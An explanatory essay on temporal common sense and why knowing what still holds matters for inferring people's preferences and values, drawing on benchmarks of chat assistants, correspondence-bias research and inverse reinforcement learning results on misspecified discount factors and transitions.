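# Temporal common sense and inferring what people value

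## What temporal common sense is and why reading people needs it

Temporal common sense is everyday knowledge of how long things last, when and how often they usually happen, in what order, and whether something that was true a while ago is still true. People learn it from experience and use it whenever they try to work out what someone else wants. It now matters for language models too, the systems behind chatbots and AI assistants, because users return to the same conversation over weeks or months and expect advice that fits their current lives.

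*Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an ordinary case in which a user books a medical check-up for 6 May through an assistant. The assistant keeps notes on how to prepare: fast beforehand, bring the confirmation documents and rest early. On 5 June, with nothing added in between, the user returns to the conversation and asks how to plan the evening.

On 5 May the right answer would have been to follow the fasting rules and go to bed early. On 5 June that advice is useless, for reasons that depend on many unstated facts. A check-up takes hours, so it is not still under way. Fasting is only useful before the tests. Most people have a check-up once a year at most, so a second one tomorrow morning is unlikely. "Tonight" in an old note refers to an evening that has passed. People miss appointments and clinics move them, so the user may not have gone even though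 the date has passed. A sensible reply would leave out the preparation, suggest something for a normal evening, and perhaps ask whether the check-up took place.

### Five kinds of knowledge

The usual breakdown comes from Zhou, Khashabi and colleagues (2019), in *"Going on a vacation" takes longer than "Going for a walk"*, who needed one in order to build a set of test questions. They distinguish five kinds of knowledge:

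- Duration, or how long an event takes. A holiday lasts longer than a walk.
- Order. People break a leg first and go to hospital afterwards, even if the story mentions the hospital first.
- Typical time. Dinner happens in the evening, and most offices open on weekday mornings.
- Frequency. Many people go to work five days a week and to the dentist once or twice a year.
- Persistence (Zhou and colleagues call it stationarity), or whether a state goes on holding. A birthplace never changes, a home address usually holds for years, and being in the bath holds for half an hour.

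These expectations have exceptions. Wenzel and Jatowt (2023), in *An Overview Of Temporal Commonsense Reasoning and Acquisition*, describe temporal common sense as what the average person expects, and point out that some people shower at night even if most shower in the morning. So temporal common sense supplies a first guess about a person, and anything known about that person should correct it. For example, asking for breakfast ideas at six in the evening may seem confused, but it makes sense for a nurse who works nights.

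People often make requests that depend on this knowledge without stating it. Nair, Sankar and Pal (2025), in *TComQA*, give the example of a parent who asks an assistant to arrange a babysitter "for the evening" or "for the vacation". The parent needs someone for four or five hours in the first case and for days in the second, but doesn't give a number in either. An assistant that gets the duration wrong has misunderstood what the parent wants, even if it parsed the sentence correctly.

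Temporal common sense is closely related to date arithmetic and knowledge of dated facts, but distinct from both. Date arithmetic shows that 6 May to 5 June is 30 days. It takes common sense to infer from those 30 days that the check-up is over and that any results have probably arrived. In Wenzel and Jatowt's example, it is common sense that a presidential term lasts years and not minutes, while the name of the US president in 2009 is a fact to look up.

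Models can calculate how much time has passed and still miss why it matters. *Before You Continue* (2026) tests whether 13 models, acting as chat assistants, notice when the passage of time makes a request unsafe. The models correctly answered 92.4% of 3,042 direct questions about how much time had passed. But in one of the two test sets, they missed the safety problem 62.1% of the time when they had worked out the interval correctly for the same scenario.

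*Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time* (Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) looked for separate faculties in models for calculating and understanding time, and did not find them. Test designers often divide questions about time into arithmetic and "semantics", meaning before-and-after relations and causes. The researchers trained six small open models on questions of one type, then checked whether the models improved on a different dataset of the same type. Accuracy rose by 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on the dataset used for training, but changed by only −3.2 to +1.1 points on the other. The researchers also rated the questions on 18 mental demands and found that scores depended more on knowledge than on calculation or logic, so models did well mostly by remembering how time typically works.

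Their "semantics" is not quite the same as temporal common sense, and the transfer experiment used only two families of tests. The distinction between computing an interval and knowing what it implies still holds, but the results weaken the case for treating a score on a "temporal reasoning" benchmark as a measure of either ability.

### When a record stops being a guide

The temporal validity of a statement, plan, permission or preference is the period during which it holds. *Temporal Validity Change Prediction* (Wenzel and Jatowt, 2024) defines this formally for statements: TV(s, t) is true if the information in statement s is valid at time t, and false otherwise. Its example is "I am driving home from work". A reader knows from the usual length of a commute that this is almost certainly no longer true five hours later. If the writer adds that there is a massive traffic jam, the statement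 may hold for longer. Sometimes the extra information does not mention time. A reader who learns that an appointment is in a sleep laboratory will realise that it probably lasts all night.

To judge validity, a reader therefore combines several of the five kinds of knowledge: persistence (whether something expires at all), typical time (when it happens) and duration (how long it takes). A single message can also contain information that expires at different times, as Wenzel and Jatowt found in a third of the posts in a sample from Twitter.

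The t in the formula is the reference time, the moment that an answer or action is for. Usually that is now, but a user can set a different time by asking, for example, what they should have been doing on 20 April to prepare. Su and colleagues use the date the user names, or the current time if the user names none. Elapsed time is the gap between a message or observation and the reference time. The bookings in their experiment date from 1 March, so 96 days have elapsed by 5 June.

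The booking record is still correct. "The user booked a check-up for 6 May" will always be true, and it will always show which date the user chose, but it stops being a useful guide to action once that date passes. "The user has a check-up coming up" is stale in June, meaning that it was correct when recorded in March but no longer is. A database can therefore be free of errors and still lead to bad advice. Su and colleagues label the appointment "upcoming" before its date and "passed-unresolved" after it. The second label is a warning, because the record contains a plan but no outcome.

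A clean switch from valid to invalid describes an appointment well, but other things less well. *Chronocept* (2025) treats validity as a probability that changes over time and can rise before it falls. The fasting note, for example, is of little use in March, matters most on the evening of 5 May, and is worthless on 7 May. When someone mentions that they are looking for a new flat, no one can name the day on which that will stop being true. A friend would assume the search was still on a week after hearing about it, but would ask after a year.

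### Preferences, values, instructions and permissions

What an assistant knows about a person includes several things that expire in different ways.

A preference is what a person would choose among given options in given circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) illustrates this with someone choosing between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks, whose preference depends on whether she wants to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Once the shelter is up, she may have no more use for bricks, although she would choose them again if she needed a shelter again. Preferences can also change because a person's beliefs or tastes do. For example, someone who buys fluoride toothpaste because they think it prevents cavities may well stop buying it if they no longer think so.

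A value is a lasting concern that explains many of a person's preferences. Caring about their health might explain why someone wants toothpaste, a check-up and early nights, and they can still care about it after those preferences have passed. Values do change, sometimes abruptly, after an illness or the birth of a child. But they don't end on a set date, and someone dropping one preference is weak evidence that they no longer hold the value behind it.

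An instruction is a request for the assistant to do something, or to do it in a certain way. It lapses when the assistant has carried it out, when the user replaces it, or when events make it pointless. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, treats an instruction as superseded if a later message of equal authority contradicts, overrides or makes it irrelevant, for example by changing the context. It is often hard to tell whether a user has changed the subject, and in those cases the assistant should lean towards assuming that the earlier context still matters, while considering "common sense cues including the amount of time between messages". The document doesn't specify a number of hours or days, so the model has to judge the gap using temporal common sense.

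A permission allows an assistant to do something that would otherwise be off limits, such as spending the user's money. It needs a firmer time limit, because acting on an outdated permission can do damage that is hard to undo. OpenAI requires every "scope of autonomy", the agreed bounds within which an assistant may act alone, to include a shutdown timer. When the timer runs out, the assistant must stop until the user confirms a new scope. In the document's example of a business trip, the assistant proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit for finishing the bookings. OpenAI intends its models to follow these rules, but acknowledges in the same document that its production models do not yet fully behave this way.

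Suppose the check-up user had also said in March that they preferred morning appointments, asked for a reminder to fast, and let the assistant log in to the clinic's website to move the booking if necessary. By 5 June the reminder is no longer needed. The permission to log in presumably ended with the appointment, even though nobody withdrew it. The user probably still prefers mornings, unless that depended on a job they have since left. The concern for health that led to the booking has most likely not changed. Wiping the whole record on 7 May would therefore be as much of a mistake as continuing to treat all of it as current.

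### Behaviour as evidence

Value inference means working out what people care about from what they say and do. Choices are incomplete evidence of this because they depend on beliefs as well as wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this point as an important objection to defining preferences purely in terms of choices, which would leave little to infer. Some economists tried to define them that way, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal. A student, for example, chooses a degree course based on what she thinks it will lead to. Two students can make the same choice for quite different reasons, and an observer cannot tell those reasons apart without knowing what each student believed and what else was on offer.

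The explanation for someone's behaviour also depends on the date. If the check-up user skips dinner on 5 May, the check-up explains it, and an observer learns nothing about their appetite, though perhaps a little about how willingly they follow medical instructions. If they skip dinner on 5 June, there must be another reason. They might be ill, dieting or short of money, or they might have had a late lunch. An observer who believes it is still early May will attribute the skipped dinner to the check-up and look no further.

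Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, describes this kind of reasoning. An observer starts with how plausible each explanation seemed beforehand, then considers how likely the behaviour would be if each explanation were correct. The observer then shifts belief towards the explanations that make the behaviour more likely, and shifts it further when the difference in likelihood is larger. The date matters most at the second step. Nearly everyone skips dinner the night before a fasting test, whether they enjoy dinner or not, so skipping it barely favours either possibility. On a free evening, people who enjoy dinner usually eat it, so skipping it is much stronger evidence that someone doesn't enjoy it.

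Statements work the same way. "No more meetings, I'm exhausted" is good evidence about what someone wants this week. An assistant that saves it as "dislikes meetings", without the date, turns it into a trait and may keep acting on it long after the person has rested.

### What a language model has to go on

Someone who meets a friend after a month apart has lived through that month. A language model has no such experience between messages, so it has to judge time from its training text, the conversation, and whatever the surrounding software adds.

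A model gets its temporal common sense from its training text, which is patchy because people rarely state the obvious. *Temporal Common Sense Acquisition with Minimal Supervision* (Zhou et al., 2020) calls this problem reporting bias. People may never write down how long it takes to open a door or how often they go to work. But they do mention going to work on particular days of the week, and a model can infer the frequency from that.

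Training text also ends at some date, which leaves a model with a built-in current year. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) measured this through grammar. The researchers gave models the words "In [year] there" and checked whether the most likely next verb was in the past tense, as in "In 1960 there was". A model's implied current year is the first year for which the past tense stops being more likely. In 13 models trained only to continue text, it fell within 0.85 years of the end of the training data on average. The researchers then stated a different year in the prompt. Models gave that year 94.6% of the time when asked directly what year it was, but the verb test shifted to it only 1.7% of the time. A model can thus report the date correctly while its grammar still follows an older one. The study tested verb tense, not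 advice, on fairly small open models, so it is unclear how far the implied year affects what users read.

Dates in a conversation can play different roles. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a test of what models know about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, distinguishes a date in the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message), which may set the present, from a date in the question, which may only specify the period being asked about. For example, someone who asks which district an address belonged to in 2024 is not claiming that it is 2024.

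Anything more has to come from the software. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tries adding a timestamp to each message, with or without a note such as "2 minutes passed" that saves the model from doing the subtraction. Su and colleagues compare a clock the model can consult, the current date in the user's request, and an explicit note on whether the appointment date has passed. Without such help, a model cannot tell 5 May from 5 June, because the saved notes and the question about the evening are identical on both days.

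## The argument that value inference depends on knowing what still holds

The case for treating temporal common sense as a prerequisite for value inference has four premises:

1. What someone does is evidence of their values only in light of the situation they were in.
2. That situation includes what has expired, what is due and what has changed.
3. An observer who gets the situation wrong will tend to put the behaviour down to the person's values.
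4. If the observer keeps making the same mistake, more observations of the same kind will not correct it.

If all four are right, a model that cannot tell what still holds will misread people, and will often be confident when it does.

### A carton of milk

Someone throws away a carton of milk. An observer wants to know whether this person is careless about waste or averse to it, and at first considers the two equally likely. Date labels vary in meaning, but in this example the milk is good until its date and has clearly spoiled a month later.

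Suppose a careless person throws away 30% of cartons that are still in date, and a waste-averse person throws away 2%. For cartons a month past the date, those figures rise to 95% and 90%. Because the observer started at even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the person is careless as the chance that a careless person would discard the carton, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance that a waste-averse person would.

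| What the observer believes about the milk | Chance of discarding if careless | Chance of discarding if averse | Resulting probability of "careless" |
|---|---|---|---|
| In date | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| A month past its date | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| Could be either, 50:50 | 0.625 | 0.46 | 0.58 |

The discarded carton is strong evidence of carelessness in the first row and almost none in the second. The figures are invented, but the contrast would hold for any figures in which careless people throw away good milk much more often than waste-averse people do, and both throw away bad milk about equally often. In the third row, the observer can't see the date, so they average over both possibilities and their estimate barely changes. If the milk was in fact a month old, their estimate of 0.58 is close to the 0.51 they would have reached by knowing the date, whereas wrongly assuming the milk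 was fresh would have given 0.94.

The opposite mistake makes an observer miss a real trait. An observer who mistakes fresh milk for old milk will put the probability of carelessness at 0.51 when the evidence supports 0.94.

### Behaviour and the situation behind it

What a person's behaviour shows about their values depends on the situation they thought they were in. Someone who dislikes waste will still throw away a fresh carton if they misread the label, just as anyone else would. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) built a program that accounts for people's beliefs when it infers their preferences from the routes they take, in simulation, to find a meal. In one case, the person heads towards a noodle shop that is closed. If they firmly believed it was open, the route makes most sense if they like noodles a lot, but if they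 knew it was closed, the route is no evidence either way about whether they like noodles.

An obvious way around this problem is to ask. Someone who threw out milk can explain that it was off, so nobody has to infer the reason. Asking often works better than guessing, but models rarely do it unprompted. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 real queries to a commercial assistant and found that over half lacked critical information. Seven models, from small open models to frontier ones, asked a follow-up question in fewer than 11% of those cases. Training can change this. A model trained for the study to ask questions did so on more than 88% of vague queries, without asking needless questions when queries were complete.

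Those queries had gaps, such as a request for a laptop with no budget, but a stale record looks complete. "Prefers savoury food" reads the same whether the user said it last week or five years ago, so an assistant needs some idea of how long such preferences last before it has any reason to ask whether this one still holds.

Models mostly act on a stated preference even when the conversation contains a reason to ask whether it still holds. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, wrote conversations in which a user states a preference and later casts doubt on it. For example, one user who likes savoury food mentions that she has been exploring local bakeries. When a preference had become uncertain in this way, human judges chose the reply that simply acted on it 8.5% of the time, but 59% of replies from eight models mainly did so.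 The models picked a suitable reply from four candidates 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time. The doubt in this experiment comes from what the user says, so a long gap between messages would presumably be an even weaker prompt to ask.

If an assistant asks a question once and saves the answer, that answer can go out of date too. The assistant can't ask about everything every day, so it still has to judge which answers are likely to be out of date and which mistakes would be serious.

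### What has expired, what is due and what has changed

In a post about the pitfalls of inferring values from behaviour, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who travels to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes that this person knew everything relevant will wrongly conclude that they wanted a walk rather than a drink. Changes in someone's life cause similar mistakes, often before the person has mentioned them. *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how well assistants keep up with users over long periods, focuses on cases where an event implies a new preference that the user has not yet stated.

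Knowing what still holds takes more than access to a clock, because a model must also work out what the time implies. In the check-up experiment, Su and colleagues gave models a clock to consult. Once the appointment date had passed, models that checked the clock still treated the appointment as upcoming in 42 of 92 answers. When the researchers added a note stating whether the date had passed, the models made this mistake in none of 189 answers. The models differed greatly, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash making the mistake in 20 of 24 answers after checking the clock and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in none of 21. A clock is therefore enough for some models, at least for synthetic appointments with a definite date.

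The note worked because the software had done the comparison for the model. Software can do the same for anything with a date on it, including milk. That is a real concession to the objection, since it means that some of the necessary knowledge can sit outside the model. But even the note left something to infer. With it in place, 102 of the 189 answers used wording associated with having completed the appointment, although nobody had said that the user went. (The count includes hedged mentions, so it overstates how many answers simply assumed it.)

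Many things have no date that a model can compare with the current time. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* tests whether models look something up again when people would, in settings that range from published regulations to share prices. With a timestamp on every message, none of the 18 models scored above 65% for agreement with people, where guessing scores 50%. Most models responded to the timestamps by looking things up more often, including things that people thought needed no checking. Timestamps alone did not give models this judgment, but it can be learned, since training on examples of people's choices produced large gains in small open models.

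### Where the mistake ends up

In the milk example, an observer with the wrong date has to blame the person's character, because nothing else in the example can vary. Real observers can consider other explanations, so the third premise needs separate evidence.

Some support for this argument comes from research on how people judge each other. Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, review decades of experiments in which people explain behaviour by lasting traits when the situation would account for it. In one well-known experiment, the experimenters randomly picked some participants to be quizmasters, who wrote questions from their own obscure knowledge. The contestants got many of them wrong, and onlookers concluded that the quizmasters were brighter. Gilbert and Malone suspect that the main cause of such errors may be that observers don't know about the situation. They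 point out that the forces acting on someone are often "temporally or spatially removed" from the behaviour. For instance, someone watching a child today can't see a warning the child received last week.

Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the “Bias” in “The Correspondence Bias”*, argue that much of this is sound reasoning. Their example is a museum visitor who puts money in a donation jar while an attendant watches. Some people would give nothing even then, so a donation is still some evidence of generosity. They let a be the probability of donating, s the push from the situation and d the person's disposition, and write:

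log(a / (1 − a)) = s + d

With nobody watching, s is 0, and a person with d = 1 donates 73% of the time. If the attendant raises s to 1.5, that rises to 92%. Similarly, in the milk example, even spoiled milk moves the estimate slightly, from 0.50 to 0.51, which is not irrational.

This defence of human judgment depends on the observer using the right value of s. Someone who doesn't notice the attendant will set s to 0, see people donating 92% of the time and infer a disposition of about 2.5 instead of 1. The rest of the arithmetic is correct, but the observer has counted the attendant's whole influence as generosity. So the third premise can hold even if neither people nor models are biased. It still needs the word "tend", because observers can also err in the other direction. Gilbert and Malone cite an experiment in which supervisors overestimated how much their own monitoring explained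 an employee's honest work, and so underrated the employee's honesty.

Perhaps language models can avoid the error, because they are trained on so many accounts of why people do things. A result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) helps explain why this might work. The paper describes a person as a reward function R, which scores what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R), and for any behaviour and any R, some planner connects the two. For example, someone who hates waste and acts sensibly behaves identically to someone who loves waste but always acts against their own wants. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which description is right, because the second person is about as simple to describe as the first. Knowing exactly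 what the person would do in every circumstance doesn't settle it either. The observer has to bring some assumptions about how wants lead to actions, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. The percentages in the milk example are assumptions of this kind.

Armstrong later proposed, in *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, that language models could supply these assumptions. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had objected that nobody would seriously suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose the 1997 chess game he won against the computer Deep Blue. Armstrong agreed, but had tried to lose to a young daughter at chess, and sometimes failed. The same poor move can therefore reflect different goals, and GPT-3 could distinguish between them. When the prompt said that Kasparov had played a weak queen move against Deep Blue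 with $700,000 at stake, GPT-3 answered that he definitely wanted to win. When the opponent was a daughter he wanted to encourage, it answered that he probably cared more about her enjoying the game.

The test used a handful of prompts on GPT-3, which is now very old, and current models should find them easy. But both prompts describe the situation, so GPT-3 only had to infer the goal. "Threw away a carton of milk" doesn't include the date, and a note saved in March doesn't include the fact that it is now June, so a model would have to work out the situation first. Armstrong also cautions that the method works on descriptions, so they have to match the world, which a stale description no longer does even if it was accurate when written.

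The proposal weakens the argument in one way, because models have already learned from text that milk goes off and that people then throw it away. If value inference requires temporal common sense, models already have some of it, and the difficulty is more often in using what they have learned.

### Watching for longer

Suppose the observer sees the same person throw away ten cartons of milk, all a month past their date. If the observer reads the dates correctly, the estimated probability that the person is careless rises only to about 0.63. If the observer takes all ten cartons for fresh milk, each one multiplies the odds of carelessness by 15, bringing them to more than 500 billion to one. Even a single mistake raises the probability to 0.96 when the observer reads the other nine cartons correctly.

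Good evidence has little effect after that. Suppose the person then finishes ten cartons that really are fresh, which an averse person does more reliably than a careless one. An observer who had every date right would now put the probability that the person is careless at about 0.06, but an observer who misread the first ten would still be almost certain of it.

A suspicious observer could catch this mistake, because even a careless person would throw away ten fresh cartons in a row only about six times in a million. If the observer had considered that the whole batch might be old, the ten discards would have been strong evidence for it, and the estimate would have been 0.63 again. The mistake persists only when the observer's model rules out the true explanation. Statisticians call such a model misspecified, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* analyses mathematically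 how robust reward inference is to misspecification.

Steinhardt and Evans show the same thing with a deadline. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. They gave her choices, one day at a time, to a program that assumes people plan rationally apart from random slips. A rational person who cared about the task would have started on day one, so each day of waiting counted as evidence that Alice didn't care. After six days the program assigned a very high probability to her not caring. When she finished the task on the last day, its estimate of how much she cared only returned to roughly where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to random slips. A second program, which allowed for procrastination, never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

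An observer can also predict someone's behaviour well without understanding them. In another of their examples, a person spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that models this person as enjoying boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly 99% of the time.

The premise is about more data of the same kind, which leaves open whether a different kind would help. de Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that people's values can be inferred from their other values as well as from their behaviour. His example is Miriam, who wants not to have flu and believes that vaccination helps. An observer who knows this can infer that she wants the vaccine before she does anything about it. (He uses "value" for anything a person wants, including what would be a preference in the sense used here.) If nobody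 wants a vaccination for its own sake, its value to Miriam is the difference it makes to her prospects:

V(vaccinated) = [expected value with the vaccine] − [expected value without it]

If flu is worth −100 to her and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, then being vaccinated is worth −4 − (−10) = 6 to her.

This is a useful check on behaviour. An observer who knows that someone regularly plans meals around leftovers has a reason to doubt that they are careless about waste, even if there is food in their bin. But the probabilities still depend on time. Suppose Miriam had a flu vaccination last autumn. People usually need a new one each year, and if she knows this, another is worth 6 to her again. An observer who thinks the old one still protects her will put her risk at 4% with or without another, calculate a value of zero and conclude that she won't want it. Such errors matter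 less for more basic values, since Miriam's wish to avoid flu is the same every winter. They matter more when the observer infers from that wish what she wants this week.

### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

Calling temporal common sense a prerequisite could mean that it is logically necessary, so that nobody could infer any value without it. Only a conceptual argument could establish this, not a benchmark. The argument might be that a value is by definition a lasting concern, so attributing one already involves a claim about time. A single clear counterexample would refute the claim of logical necessity. A possible one comes from De Font-Reaulx, who says he is highly confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he doesn't know, would rather not have a scorpion in his bedroom tonight. Anyone defending logical necessity would have to show how that inference depends on knowledge of durations,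 order or expiry.

A weaker claim is that temporal common sense is necessary in practice, meaning that inference sometimes succeeds without it but not reliably across ordinary situations. Experiments could support this by keeping a person's words and actions fixed, changing only the date, and scoring a model's conclusions about the person. Those conclusions would have to be wrong without the temporal knowledge and right with it, and no other information could work equally well in its place. Su and colleagues' experiment has this form, but it scores advice about the evening, not beliefs about the user.

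How often the date makes a difference also matters. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a dataset for testing personalised assistants, includes an analysis of 1,554 sustained interests drawn from real users' online activity. Users kept returning to 77% of them, while 13% faded. A system that ignored time would have been right about most of these interests. But choosing sustained interests favours the ones that last, and repeatedly engaging with a category is not the same as holding a value. The percentages also don't measure how much harm a mistake would do.

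The weakest version of the claim is that temporal common sense is one helpful input among several. Researchers could test this by removing one source of information at a time: dates, the chance to ask the person, knowledge of the person's other values, or a longer history. The results would support this version if removing the dates made inferences only slightly worse, or if the other sources made up for the loss. Finding a model that was poor at judging what no longer held but good at inferring people's values would also support it, and would be strong evidence against the claim that temporal common sense is necessary in practice.

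## What a wrong model of time does to inferred rewards

Most mathematical work on value inference is about reward inference, also called inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer watches someone act and estimates a numerical description of what they want. Time appears in several places in the mathematics, so we can calculate what happens when the observer gets each of them wrong.

The basic ingredients are:

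- States (s), which describe how things stand at one moment, such as having soup in the fridge on Tuesday.
- Actions (a), which are what the person can do in a state, such as eating the soup or leaving it.
- Transition probabilities (τ), which give the chance of each next state s′ after an action. Knowledge of how long things last belongs here, including the chance that the soup is still good on Friday.
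- A reward function, R(s, a, s′), which scores how much the person wants each step.
- A discount factor (γ) between 0 and 1. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so a low γ describes an impatient person.

The total value of a course of events is the sum of its discounted rewards:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected G. The observer sees the person's policy and infers R from it using a behavioural model, which is an assumption about how wants lead to actions. The simplest is that people always act optimally. A common alternative, Boltzmann rationality, is that people sometimes make mistakes, but rarely ones that greatly reduce expected G.

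An observer who only wanted to imitate the person could copy their policy, the list of what they do in each situation, but that list is long and covers only those situations. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Ng and Russell, who formulated the problem in 2000, argued that a reward function often describes behaviour much more compactly.

### Two items and a delay

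Suppose a person can have item A now or item B three steps later, and takes A. They value B at 1.5 times A, but discount future rewards by a factor of 0.8 per step. With a three-step delay, B is worth 1.5 × 0.8³ ≈ 0.77 times as much as A to them now, so taking A is the right choice for them.

An observer who sees only this choice can put an upper limit on how much B is worth. The limit depends on the discount factor they assume.

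| Assumed discount factor | Weight of a reward three steps away | What the choice of A implies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.512 | B is worth at most 1.95 times A |
| 0.9 | 0.729 | B is worth at most 1.37 times A |
| 1 (no discounting) | 1 | B is worth no more than A |

Only the first row allows the true figure of 1.5. The observer who assumes no discounting ranks A above B, so an assistant relying on that ranking would bring the person A even when both were available at once.

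More choices of the same kind can make the observer surer of a wrong answer. If B is one step away, the person takes it, because 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2. If B is two steps away, they take A, because 1.5 × 0.64 = 0.96. An observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.9 can explain both choices by concluding that B is worth between 1.11 and 1.23 times A. This range is narrower than before, but it still excludes the true value of 1.5.

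A choice between different quantities of A and B, all available immediately, would expose the mistake. If values add up, three Bs are worth 4.5 and four As are worth 4, so the person would take the three Bs. That choice shows that B is worth more than 1.33 times A, whatever the discount factor.

### A deadline the observer cannot see

Now suppose the person is perfectly patient, with a discount factor of 1, and still values B at 1.5 times A. A is a job offer, and B is a better job that they have a 60% chance of being offered in three weeks.

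If the first employer were happy to wait, the person would wait too. Waiting would be worth 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.3, because they would get B with probability 0.6 and otherwise fall back on A. But the offer lapses tonight, so waiting means getting B or nothing. That is worth only 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, so they take A.

An observer who doesn't know about the deadline believes that the person turned down an option worth 1.3 to get one worth 1 immediately. If the observer knows how much the person likes each job, they must conclude that the person is impatient, with a discount factor below about 0.92 a week. If the observer knows instead that the person is patient, they will conclude that the person prefers A. Both conclusions are false, and an observer who knew when the offer lapsed would draw neither.

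Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, describe a general framework that shows where this error comes in. They treat almost any behaviour as a choice c from a set of options C, with probability

P(c | r, C) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′))

where r is the reward, β is how reliably the person picks the better option, and the sum runs over everything in C. Often nobody lists the options, so the observer has to guess them, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can lead to worse inferences. An observer who misses the deadline includes "wait, then fall back on A" in the sum, although the person never had that option. In some cases such mistakes are catastrophic for the inference, as Freedman, Shah and Dragan showed in work summarised by Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

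### When an observer loses the guarantee

An observer who correctly assumes Boltzmann rationality, and who has the right discount factor, the right transitions and unlimited data, will recover a reward function that ranks every policy as the person's own would. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by the Oxford computer scientists Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, shows that an observer with a wrong discount factor or wrong transitions may instead infer a reward function whose optimal policies differ from those of the true one.

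The proof uses changes to a reward function that leave behaviour as it was. One of them, potential shaping, moves reward earlier or later and adjusts the amount to make up for the discounting. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and set

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

For example, suppose the new reward function adds 9 for entering an optional detour and subtracts 10 one step later. At a discount factor of 0.9, the loss counts for 9, so it cancels the gain and the detour is as attractive as before. An observer who assumes 0.9 therefore can't use behaviour to tell the old and new reward functions apart. But for a person who discounts at 0.8, the loss counts for only 8, so the new function makes the detour better by 1. If the observer picks the wrong function, an assistant that uses it to plan for this person may send them on a detour they don't want.

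The other change, S′-redistribution, concerns uncertain outcomes. It allows any change that keeps the expected reward of each action the same under the transition probabilities τ:

E[R₁(s, a, S′)] = E[R₂(s, a, S′)], where S′ is drawn from τ(s, a)

Suppose an observer thinks that soup left until Friday has a 90% chance of still being good. One person scores good soup at +1 and spoiled soup at −9, so by the observer's estimate, leaving the soup is worth 0 to them on average. Another person scores both outcomes at 0. The observer therefore expects the two people to behave identically. If the soup really has only a 50% chance of lasting, leaving it is worth −4 to the first person and still 0 to the second. Because the observer misjudges how long soup keeps, they can't tell someone who hates spoiled food from someone who is indifferent to it.

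For the discount factor, the theorem requires that the behavioural model predict the same policy for any two rewards that differ only by potential shaping, and that the person's actions make some difference to what happens next. For transitions, it requires that the model predict the same policy for any two rewards that differ only by S′-redistribution. The standard behavioural models meet the conditions on the model, and Skalse and Abate expect most natural alternatives to meet them too.

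A wrong discount factor may do no harm when the observer already knows a lot about the reward function. For example, if only one transition carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are optimal. This exception doesn't apply to the choice between A and B, which involves two rewards at different times.

### How much harm a small error does

Skalse and Abate themselves raised the objection that a slightly wrong discount factor should produce only a slightly wrong answer. They noted that their theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, and that nearly correct assumptions would presumably lead to similar policies. In the example with A and B, an observer who assumes a discount factor of 0.81 instead of 0.8 will put the upper limit for B at 1.88 instead of 1.95, which hardly matters.

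Their next paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that the intuition fails as a general rule. It measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when they rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. A distance of about 0.5 means that the two are almost unrelated. Skalse and Abate proved that an observer who assumes the wrong discount factor or the wrong transitions can't be guaranteed to infer a reward function within any distance smaller than 0.5 of the true one, however small the error in the assumption.

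This is because potential shaping can add and subtract amounts of any size. Suppose the observer assumes a discount factor of 0.801 and the true one is 0.8. The observer can't rule out a reward function that adds 8,010 for entering the detour and subtracts 10,000 one step later. These amounts cancel at 0.801, but at 0.8 they leave a gain of 10, which could easily outweigh everything else the person cares about on that route.

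This is an odd worst case, because few people have preferences in which enormous gains and losses cancel almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding such reward functions might avoid some of their negative results, provided the true one isn't excluded too. Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had also found that small, deliberately constructed biases in behaviour could cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under assumptions they considered reasonable, they found that this error was at most proportional to the error in the behavioural model, and they supported this with simulated and human data. Skalse and Abate object that one of these assumptions, a technical condition called strong log-concavity, is hard to interpret, and that Hong and Bhatia did not establish whether it usually holds.

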